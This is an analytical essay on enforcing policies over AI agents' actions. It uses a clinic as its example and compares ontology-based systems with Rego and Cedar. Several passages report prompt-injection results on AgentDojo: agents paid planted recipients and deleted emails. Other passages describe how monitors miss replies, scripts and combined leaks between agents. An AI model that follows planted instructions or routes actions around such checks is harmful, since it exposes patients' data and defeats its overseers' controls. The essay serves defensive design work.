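The clinic checks its agent's email, chat and shared folders. The agent also keeps the doctors' calendar, which an outside staffing agency can open. If the agent types "child's chemotherapy review" into an appointment, no enforcement point checks the entry before the agency's staff can read it. Mediation became incomplete when somebody gave the agency access to the calendar, and nobody thought of that as a change to the agent's security.

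The remedy is to close every route out of the agent's environment except those that pass through a check, and to connect no new tool until it has an enforcement point. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as a job for whoever runs the computers, since a policy can't restrict an action that never reaches the policy engine. Staff then have to wait for new tools and may never get some of them. If the clinic rents its agent from a supplier that provides only logs, the remedy isn't available, and the clinic could discover a disclosure but not prevent it.

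An intercepted action can still have an effect that its description omits. Suppose the agent writes a script to remove duplicate appointments, and the script also saves the list of patients in a folder that a marketing contractor can open. The enforcement point reports only "run script". Kaptein and colleagues suggest checking each request that a script makes to the operating system, much as Tether does, though this would sometimes block harmless work. The clinic could instead ban scripts and provide a separate tool for each routine job. Those tools would be easier to check, but the agent could no longer do jobs that nobody has built a tool for.

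Other harmful outputs involve no tool call. A patient asks the clinic's agent in a chat window whether to stop taking a blood thinner before having a tooth out, and the agent tells him to stop. A monitor that checks only tool calls cannot catch this. *NOMOS* reports the same gap in tests of a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, eight attacks succeeded on AgentDojo's travel tasks. In six of them, the attacker wanted only a recommendation in the agent's reply, which requires no tool call.

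The clinic could treat each reply as an action and hold it until a program has classified it. That program would have to recognise medical advice in ordinary prose, so it would probably be a second language model, whose classifications may vary. Patients would also wait longer for every answer. Limiting the agent to approved answers on medical questions would be more reliable, but a patient with an unusual question would only be given a phone number to call.

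### Things in the wrong class

Missing links in an ontology can leave whole kinds of record unprotected, and a single document can also end up in the wrong class when its contents change. Suppose the clinic's ontology classifies everything in the templates folder as stationery, which the agent may send to anyone. A receptionist fills in a blank referral letter with a patient's name and diagnosis and saves it in the same folder. The letter is still classified as stationery, so the policy allows the agent to send the patient's diagnosis to anyone.

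Some files have no class. *NOMOS* recommends preconditions over prohibitions for rules about confirmation and authorisation, because a missing fact then blocks the action instead of letting it through. The clinic could apply the same principle by using the permission suggested earlier, which covers only files that staff have marked as free of patient information.

Somebody would have to mark the files, though, and the referral letter would still go out if it inherited the blank template's mark. The clinic could cancel the mark after every edit, but then staff would have to recheck a price list even after a spelling correction.

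Learning the ontology from an agent's past runs doesn't remove this gap. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SecureGARD depends on how detailed its initial statements are and on what its training runs included. SecureGARD will therefore tend to omit rare situations, which testers are also likely to leave out.

### Permitted steps to a forbidden end

The clinic's manager asks the agent to reduce the number of missed appointments. The policy allows the agent to cancel appointments because patients often ask it to. The agent finds everyone who has missed two visits and cancels all their future bookings. Missed appointments fall, but the patients who have the most trouble getting to the clinic lose their care. The policy allowed each cancellation and has no rule about this result.

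*NOMOS* measured a version of this problem in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. Its rules for AgentDojo's simulated bank allow payments to anyone the user has named or who already appears in the user's transaction history. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, no money reached an attacker's account, but in 11 of 140 attacked runs the agent followed planted instructions and paid a total of $41,250 to people in the history. Of this, $40,000 was paid in a task where the user had only asked a question.

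One remedy is to require a specific request for each action. *NOMOS* proposes this for payments but does not test it. The clinic could let the agent cancel an appointment only if the patient has asked. If a doctor fell ill, someone would then have to cancel thirty appointments by hand or write another permission.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest simulating how the agent would continue before allowing its next step. The simulation would probably need a language model, so the same step might pass on one run and fail on another, and they leave open whether anyone can avoid this. They also assume that agents don't plan around the rules. They consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile for an agent that has long-term memory and can read its own policy scores.

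A person who approves actions can recognise a bad result that no rule mentions, but only if the request shows it. A manager who received the cancellations one at a time would probably approve them all.

### Agents that each comply

At a patient's request, a clinic's reception agent confirms to her employer that she attends every Tuesday, so that she can take the time off. Someone at the company later asks a second agent, on the clinic's website, which day the addiction service is open, and it answers "Tuesday". Both agents followed their rules, but their answers together let the employer infer why she attends.

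A simple model shows how two harmless answers can add up to a disclosure. Suppose the clinic has five services, each open on a different weekday. The employer doesn't know the timetable and thinks the patient equally likely to use any of them. Let S be whether she uses the addiction service, O₁ the first agent's answer and O₂ the second's. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another:

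I(O₁; S) = 0

I(O₂; S) = 0

I(O₁, O₂; S) ≈ 0.72

Either answer alone leaves the probability at one in five, but both together settle the question and so provide the full 0.72 bits of information available about it.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that limiting what each agent's output reveals about its own secrets does not keep the whole system within those limits, because agents reuse and transform one another's outputs. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, says that step-by-step controls address these combined leaks the least. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests for them by giving each agent a table that is harmless on its own. For example, one agent's table matches customer numbers to names, and another's matches the same numbers to products.

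Using a more careful model reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in workflows where each agent knew only its own department's policies. In risky cases, the rate at which agents broke another department's rules ranged from 13.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% with GPT-5.4-mini. Separate policy engines for each department would also miss these violations if each engine held only its own department's rules.

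The clinic could keep a shared record of what its agents have told each outsider and check every new answer against it. That record would be one of the clinic's most sensitive files. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a shared record may miss violations when many agents act at once, because one agent can check the record before another's disclosure appears in it. Making agents wait for each other would prevent this but slow them all down. The record also could not include what the employer learned elsewhere, for example from a sign on the addiction service's door.

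### Words that resist definition

These remedies work only if the clinic can state what it wants to forbid. Suppose it forbids the agent from putting sensitive information in text messages, because relatives may read them. A reminder that gives only the time of an appointment seems harmless, but one that also names Dr Ames, who treats only infertility, may reveal to a patient's husband something she has not told him. Whether the name is sensitive depends on who reads the message and what that person already knows.

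*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains why such words cause trouble. Hart's example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. He thought that a more detailed rule could reduce the uncertainty but never remove it, because people who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts and therefore haven't fully decided what they want.

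The second reason, which is harder for software to deal with, is that an organization may not have decided what it wants in every case. Suppose the clinic forbids its agent to tell patients their test results, because bad news should come from a doctor. One night a result shows a dangerously high potassium level, and no doctor answers the phone. The agent could urge the patient to go to hospital, but that might count as telling him his result. Defining the policy's terms can't settle the question, because the clinic never decided whether it would rather risk alarming a patient or leave him in danger.

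This is different from an "unknown" result in open-world reasoning, which comes from missing facts. In the potassium case, the record may contain every relevant fact. If the ontology defines telling a result as sending any message about a test, the reasoner will return a definite answer that the message is forbidden.

Hart described this way of applying rules before there were computer ontologies. A lawyer can fix a word's meaning by choosing certain features and treating them as both necessary and sufficient, which is what the sign ≡ does in an OWL definition. This makes the word's use predictable, though it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

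Hart thought it worse still to give a word the same meaning in every rule of a legal system. Ontologies encourage this because their main attraction is that many rules can share one class. For example, the clinic should treat a parent as an external party under a rule about staff salaries, but not under a rule about the child's own record. The clinic could define a separate class for each rule, but then correcting one class would not improve the others.

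Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, went further than Hart, arguing in their 1958 debate that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). His counterexample was a military truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Similarly, an email from the clinic that sends a patient's allergies to an ambulance crew plainly discloses a health record to outsiders, but nobody would want the agent's monitor to block it.

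Hart answered objections of this kind by saying that a rule ending in "unless ..." is still a rule. People can follow such a rule because they can work out the exception when an emergency arises, but a program can apply only the exceptions that somebody has written down.

Legal systems have several ways of handling open texture that the clinic could copy. Legislatures set a general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and let a specialised agency fill in the details. Courts decide afterwards whether someone took reasonable care, and their decisions guide later cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) proposes using such precedents to specify rules for AI. The clinic's agent could hold doubtful messages for the privacy officer, whose decisions would serve as examples for later cases.

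*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests two other methods on language models that apply written rules. One gives the model instructions based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes, and the other repeatedly rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed some promise in making interpretations more consistent. But models can agree on a reading the clinic would reject, and Hart pointed out that principles of interpretation are themselves general rules that need interpretation.

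All these methods take staff time, and they work only if something identifies the doubtful cases. A checker with a fixed definition would block the potassium message without flagging it as doubtful.

### A formal version of "do no harm"

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wanted software agents to obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids robots to injure people. Their example is an agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. They left the vague word "harm" undefined and instead gave the agent's planner, the program that chooses its sequence of actions, two kinds of constraint.

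The first, *dont-disturb*(C), forbids the agent ever to make condition C false. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action. Write Cθ for the condition applied to particular things, and read ⊨ as "implies". A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The second, *restore*(C), applies only when the agent has finished, after n actions, and gives way if the user's goal G requires C to be false:

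if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Under a *restore* constraint, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them must pack them again afterwards, unless the user wants them unpacked. A *dont-disturb* constraint outranks the user's orders, which outrank a *restore* constraint.

To protect the documents, Weld and Etzioni use this constraint, with its terms slightly reworded here:

dont-disturb(onTape(f) ∨ isFile(f))

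If a document isn't on tape, the planner must back it up before deleting it or find another way to free space. If there is no safe way, the agent must refuse the order. The constraints can't contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

The policy is careful, but somebody has to replace the word "harm" with a list of conditions. Even the condition that a document must remain a file doesn't quite express what the user cares about, because the agent could satisfy it by emptying the document instead of deleting it, and the user's work would still be lost. A condition that protected the contents would solve this, but the agent would then have to make a backup before correcting a spelling mistake.

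The method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, that only the agent changes the world, and that the description of each action lists all its effects. None of these assumptions holds when the clinic emails the insurer, because the agent doesn't know who reads the inbox, and those readers may forward the message.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits, subtitling their paper "a call to arms" and asking whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm at all. They also identified harms that their constraints don't fit. Using up a resource is often legitimate in moderation, but finding the plan that uses least may mean examining every plan. An agent required to prevent people from harming themselves might spend all its time looking for danger instead of working.

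Newer systems have much better tools but involve a similar trade-off. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime checks on agents, certifies enforcement only relative to fixed tests of whether a term applies, and disclaims "universal semantic safety". If the test for "sensitive" is wrong, the patient's husband can still read the message even though the certificate holds.

### Whether a narrow domain needs only narrow definitions

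A clinic may reply that its agent handles claims and appointments, so nobody has to define harm. Hart's chapter supports this reply to some extent. He argued that fixed rules work well where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else. His example is killing, since its exceptions are few and fairly easy to state. He thought fixed rules also work where people need a definite answer more than any particular answer, such as which side of the road to drive on. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on computer-checked legal reasoning, suggests that deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules leave no room for competing interpretations. The clinic has many rules of this sort, such as requiring every claim to match an open entry in the billing system.

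Experiments on the airline tasks in τ²-Bench also support the reply. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four checks written in ordinary program code. One allowed a cancellation only if the booking qualified under the airline's rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken. They raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, almost entirely because of the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a cancellation. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on τ²-Bench with a policy written in Lean. Unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. When the system explained its refusals, the agents' success rate did not change significantly.

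In the same airline experiment, another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time it blocked something, even though it came from the same team and concerned the same small domain. Reddy and colleagues limit their claim to rules that a program can decide from the proposed call and the current database.

Many rules in a narrow domain don't meet that condition, because they contain broad words. The simulated bank in *NOMOS*, for example, has a rule that forbids any change the user didn't request. The program treats a payment as requested if the user named the payee or the payee is in the transaction history. It treats most other changes as requested if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay". These tests are quick and predictable, but they can't establish what the user asked for, so the agent could send $40,000 to people the user knew. The clinic would have the same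 trouble with a rule that a claim may include only the parts of a patient's record that the insurer needs.

The reply therefore holds for rules that depend on dates, amounts, identities and database entries, but not for rules about what somebody meant, needs or would find embarrassing. A clinic has many rules of the second kind, even if it gives its agent few tasks.

### The operating-system comparison

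Joshi and colleagues respond to all these gaps by comparing policies to *mandatory access control* in an operating system, where the core of the system enforces limits that ordinary users can't waive, even if someone has deceived them. Other defences have to deal with the deception. On this view, incomplete coverage isn't a reason to abandon policies, just as fraud isn't a reason to abandon file permissions.

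The comparison holds where a rule depends on facts the monitor can establish itself. In the main *NOMOS* tests on the simulated bank, the agent attempted a call containing the attacker's account or password in 183 attacked runs, and the monitor refused it every time, regardless of why the agent had attempted it.

Policy enforcement is weaker for rules about meaning. An operating system defines its own files, owners and write requests, so it can determine with certainty whether a program is trying to write to a file. A policy engine has to rely on someone else to identify an attachment as a health record. An operating system would be much less secure if it had to guess which files were private.

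Operating systems also protect users by giving risky programs very little authority, but the clinic's agent is useful because it can read records and write to outsiders. A deceived agent can do damage within its permissions. In AgentDojo's office tasks, the monitor in *NOMOS* blocked every attempt to send the user's data to an attacker, but it let the agent delete a total of 37 of the user's emails in eight runs that the benchmark counted as failed attacks.

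### Denial by default

Defenders also answer that a system can deny whatever no rule permits. An unlisted type of record or an unfamiliar tool then makes extra work for the clinic instead of causing a leak. *NOMOS* gives an idea of how much this hinders ordinary work. On the simulated bank, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In one task the monitor blocked a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill itself. The user can still pay that bill by hand, but may never recover a payment to a thief.

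Denying actions by default works only where permissions are narrow. The completed referral letter goes out because a permission to send stationery covers it, so the default rule never applies. Default denial also doesn't stop the calendar problem or the advice on blood thinners, since neither reaches the decision point. It can't prevent harm from inaction either. If an agent fails to pass on an abnormal test result, there is no action for a monitor to deny.

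Lost work can also cause harm, as it would for the patient with high potassium. Even when it only irritates staff, it puts pressure on the people who write the rules to loosen them. If staff complained often enough about blocked letters, the clinic might well let the agent send anything in the templates folder.

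## The work of writing and maintaining policies

Every complaint about a blocked letter and every new tool makes work for whoever maintains the rules. Suppose the clinic buys a service that lets its agent text patients. Before the first message goes out, somebody has to decide whether texting belongs to the same class of action as email, in which case the existing rules about sending cover it. Somebody also has to decide whether a phone that a teenage patient shares with her mother counts as the patient's or an external party's. The head of billing wants a permission for payment reminders, and the privacy officer has to rank it against the existing prohibitions. A programmer then writes an enforcement point for the service, and the clinic repeats part of this work whenever the texting company changes its product.

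### What the developers of KAoS and Rei concede

Organisations that want to share policies must first agree on a common ontology. Tonti and colleagues list this as one difficulty of the approach, and they note a similar one for Ponder, whose users must agree on interfaces. Interfaces are probably easier to agree on. For example, two hospitals can agree on the name of a "send" operation in an afternoon but may take months to agree on whether a visiting surgeon is an external party.

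A graphical editor such as KPAT hides KAoS's hard-to-read code, but Tonti and colleagues concede that the editor's developers have to keep revising it as the underlying ontologies change. Rei's simpler language also hides such code, but it is one more language to learn.

Programming the enforcement points takes the most specialised labour. Tonti and colleagues expected that turning an abstract policy into a working check would usually require at least some manual work. To enforce the rule about examination grades, a programmer has to locate the professors' agents, intercept everything they try to send to students, and query the policies with a suitable description. The programmer may even have to add code to the agents, which weakens the claim that enforcement does not need their cooperation. Tonti and colleagues hoped that libraries of ready-made enforcers would reduce this work.

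AgenticRei uses named rankings instead of the priority numbers that KAoS's users found hard to choose, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing its policies still takes expertise in both governance and logic. They add that expressive policies are useful only if teams can maintain them without such a specialist. By that standard, AgenticRei isn't ready for use in a clinic.

### Menus, templates and borrowed vocabularies

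KPAT has a general form for building policies and can also offer templates for common kinds of rule. A template for the clinic might read "[agent] must not send [kind of record] to [kind of recipient]", and the privacy officer would fill in the three blanks from menus.

Writing policies by filling in a template from menus saves time when an organisation has dozens of similar rules. However, the menus can offer only classes that are already in the ontology, so a rule written this way can't refer to a class that is missing. The template also has no blank for an exception its designer didn't foresee, such as a patient who asks for their own record. Somebody then has to extend the template or write that rule by hand.

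Part of the vocabulary can come from the tools themselves, since a tool's interface already lists its operations and arguments. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a service that turns plain English into rules. According to AWS, the service drafts candidate rules and validates them against the tools' descriptions. This should catch a rule that mentions a tool or argument that doesn't exist. But the texting service's interface specifies only that a message needs a number and some text. It doesn't specify who owns the phone, so a person still has to supply the facts that matter most for privacy.

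### Translating the handbook with a language model

The clinic probably already has its rules in a staff handbook. A language model could translate them into a policy language, so the privacy officer would not have to learn one. Palumbo and colleagues offer this for FORGE but warn that the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. The model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition, and FORGE would then enforce the mistake.

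They therefore apply two checks before a policy goes into use. One, which they call coverage, tests whether every written requirement has at least one rule. It doesn't test whether the rules cover everything the clinic doesn't want. The other, faithfulness, tests whether the text justifies every rule.

A translation can be wrong even when every requirement has a rule and the text justifies every rule. Suppose the handbook forbids sending records to drug companies or marketing firms, and the model writes a rule that mentions only drug companies. The rule passes both checks, but the prohibition no longer covers marketing firms. A reviewer can reduce this risk by splitting each sentence into single requirements before checking it.

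Palumbo and colleagues' own policies contain gaps of both kinds. The written airline and retail policies allow the agent only one tool call at a time, but no Datalog rule enforces this. Under FORGE, 34% of the airline turns with a tool call contained more than one. A coverage check should find that gap, but would be less likely to find the one in the rule that a customer must confirm a booking before the agent makes it. The Datalog version accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a customer's agreement to one booking would also count as agreement to the next.

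### How accurate the translations are

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences from the requirements documents of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system into Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) policies. NGAC is an American government standard that stores a policy as a graph of what belongs to what and who may do what. For each sentence, a language model fills in a form with fields such as the actor, the action, the resource and any condition, and ordinary code turns the forms into the graph.

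How good the results look depends on what counts as correct:

| Measure | Share of the 714 sentences |
|---|---|
| The output fits the required format | 100% |
| It matches the meaning of the sentence, apart from minor problems | 95.7% |
| It has no problem at all | 77.0% |
| It is identical to one annotator's version | 44.5% |

The last figure is too low, because it counts "appointment details" as wrong if the annotator wrote "appointment detail". The 95.7% is probably too high for a clinic, because Habib and colleagues count a name that is too general as a minor problem. They also warn about a rule that opens a patient's whole record when the sentence allows access only to the patient's identifier. That error seems minor by their definition, but in a permission it would expose the record.

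Even a small error rate adds up over a whole handbook. Suppose the clinic's has 200 clauses and a model translates each one correctly with an independent probability of 98%. On average, 200 × 0.02 = 4 clauses will be wrong. The chance that none is wrong is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 2%. To have a 95% chance of a flawless translation, the clinic would need a model that gets 99.97% of clauses right, which is about one mistake in 3,900.

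Habib and colleagues' system made errors in 31 of the 714 sentences. At that rate, it would get about nine of the clinic's 200 clauses wrong. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since 18 of the 31 were of the same kind. In those, the system recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing contains another. Clustering doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it makes a flawless translation more likely than the formula gives. Because so many of the errors are alike, one correction to the software could also remove many of them.

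To find errors, Habib and colleagues use a fixed template to turn each rule back into an English sentence, then ask a language model whether the original text states that rule. Simple code checks look for other signs of error, such as a sentence containing "must" that produced no permission, prohibition or duty. These methods flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. At these rates, the clinic would review about 21 clauses and correct about seven. One or two errors would remain, and the chance of an error-free result would rise to about 25%.

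The system can miss rules when a sentence states several. The language model checks only that the sentence states each extracted rule. If a sentence forbids three things and the system extracts two, both rules will pass and the third prohibition will be missing.

A correctly translated policy can still lose conditions when it reaches the policy engine. Of the 715 permissions in the translated policies, 98 depended on a condition, such as a registration deadline, that the standard's reference engine can't check. In the ordinary export, those permissions apply all the time. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving these permissions out of the engine and having the application check them, so a programmer has to write the checks.

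### Translation into Rego

The clinic would be more likely to use Rego than NGAC. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool from Apple that translates access rules into Rego. The tool accepted 389 of 485 statements as clear enough to translate, and 371 of the resulting policies compiled. Of these, 98.9% passed tests with requests they should deny, and 82.2% passed tests with requests they should allow.

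The first result is less impressive than it looks, since a policy that denied everything would pass every test of that kind. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures in the second group to poor tests rather than poor policies. They may be right, but the tool based both the policy and its tests on the same reading of each sentence, so the tests could repeat the policy's mistakes. The researchers plan to separate writing the policies from writing the tests.

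In September, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*. They counted a policy as correct only if it compiled, satisfied a style checker and passed both kinds of test. Asking a model once for the whole policy succeeded for 15.3% of 372 statements. A longer process, which first extracted the parts of each rule and then repaired the code, succeeded for 50.3%. Some of the failures may be only faults of style, and some policies may have passed because the tests shared their mistakes.

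A model may make errors that a compiler can't find, such as dropping the phrase "for their team" or letting every nurse do what the text allows only the assigned nurse to do. In the comparison, the single request lost the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that depended on it. The longer process kept that condition every time but still got one prohibition in eight wrong.

The clinic should spend its review time on dropped conditions and missing prohibitions, because nobody will complain about them. For a few dozen important prohibitions, the privacy officer could compare every translated rule with its source instead of relying on an automatic check to select the doubtful ones.

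### Keeping the rules up to date

A rule can stop working even though nobody has changed it. FORGE has a rule that a programming agent must scan its code before publishing it. The rule recognises publication by the words "git push" in a command, and one type of successful scan by the word "PASS" in the result of a tool with "sast_scan" in its name. If the scanner's maker changed "PASS" to "OK", the agent could not publish anything, and its users would soon notice. If the agent gained a new tool that published code without using the words "git push", the rule would not apply, and probably nobody would notice. Palumbo and colleagues say that moving the policy to a different programming assistant requires a new list of that assistant's editing and publishing tools.

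The clinic would face the same problem if its email supplier added a field for blind copies. An enforcement point that read only the "to" and "cc" fields would report an incomplete list of recipients, and an email with a hidden external recipient could pass as internal. The clinic could store a fingerprint of every tool's interface and block any tool whose fingerprint changes until a programmer has inspected it. However, the agent might then be unable to send any email after an update until the inspection was done.

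Ontologies change too. A bank that builds its policies on FIBO, the financial ontology, receives a new version every quarter, and if a class has moved, a prohibition may no longer cover some records. The bank can use a reasoner to list everything that falls under each prohibition in the old and new versions. Comparing the lists would show which classes moved, but a person would have to judge whether each move was right.

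An administrator can try a revised rule on real work before enforcing it. AWS and Google both provide a trial mode that records a rule's decisions without enforcing them. A week in this mode would show the clinic which ordinary letters a new rule would stop. It would show little about how the rule handles rare events, such as a subpoena, and the rule would protect nobody during the trial.

### Why companies mostly use simpler languages

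Companies preferred simple policy languages long before language-model agents existed. Tonti and colleagues attribute Ponder's wide adoption to the ease of implementing its policies. Its rules referred directly to operations in a program, so a programmer could implement them with little extra work.

The main products of 2026 follow Ponder's example. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway against rules written in Cedar. In April, Microsoft (2026) released a toolkit that intercepts each action and accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML, a plain format for lists and settings. Neither announcement lists OWL as a supported language. AgenticRei, the closest descendant of the older ontology-based systems, is a prototype, and Joshi and colleagues are still working to connect it to the software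 companies use to run their agents.

Microsoft has since focused on the systems that apply the rules. Its Agent Control Specification defines where in an agent's work a check takes place, what information the check receives and how its result takes effect. Microsoft describes this as the missing layer that makes languages such as Rego usable for agents. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes a broader plan to connect policies with identity, monitoring and audit evidence. An ontology-based system would also need all of these parts, so a company could reasonably build them first.

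Speed doesn't explain the preference. Microsoft reports that its engine makes 99% of decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds, but AgenticRei is fast enough that users would hardly notice the difference.

Predictability is a better explanation, at least for a cloud company that has to run rules written by thousands of customers. Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't open files or use the network, so AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes them as safe to run even when the author is untrusted. A reasoner could take a very long time to process a customer's OWL ontology, unless the company allowed only one of the simpler versions of OWL.

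Cost is also a factor, as the developers' own admissions suggest. A company that already uses Rego has staff who can read it, tools to check and test it, and connections to the rest of its software. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego for their translator partly because many other programs support it. To add an ontology, the company would have to hire or train someone and then pay for upkeep.

Editors and reasoners for OWL have existed for years, and KAoS had a graphical policy editor in 2003, but a clinic can't easily buy software that links an ontology to an agent's tools. This is partly because demand is low. Suppliers have little reason to build the link when few customers ask for it, and customers seldom ask because no supplier offers it. Industry guidance adds to the problem. Joshi and colleagues report that the groups CoSAI and OASIS recommend Cedar and Open Policy Agent by name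 in their design advice.

Many companies may not need an ontology. One of AWS's sample rules lets a refund agent process refunds of less than $500. The rule needs only the agent's name and an amount, so reasoning about classes wouldn't improve it. Even where classes matter, a simpler language such as Cedar provides much of the benefit. Suppose 30 of a hospital's rules mention health records, and the hospital introduces ten new types of record a year. Keeping a separate list of types in every rule would take 300 changes a year, while having the rules share one group in Cedar would take ten. An ontology would also take ten, unless a reasoner can classify the new types from their definitions.

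AWS's next addition, introduced in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, is a language for rules about the order of tool calls, how often an agent may make them, and their cumulative effects. AWS presumably added it because customers had run into limits in expressing rules about time and sequence, rather than about classes of things.

Most companies probably don't use ontologies for their policies mainly because they don't need them, while cost matters more to those that would benefit. A small clinic with a few dozen types of record can keep them in a group. A hospital network with hundreds of types, several legal systems and partners that use different terms has a stronger case for an ontology. It may also already maintain one for its medical records, which would lower the cost.

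Better evidence may come from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit company that promotes trust in data. In September 2026, the ODI's *Machine-readable governance* announced a project to write worked examples with companies, using FIBO, ODRL (a vocabulary for rights) and a vocabulary for data privacy. It will examine whether such vocabularies can express rules like limits on the purposes an agent can use data for, and whether a program can enforce those rules when the agent makes a query. A hospital deciding whether to pay for an ontology would benefit most from knowing how many hours each example took to write, and to revise after a tool changed, compared with the same rules in Rego or Cedar.
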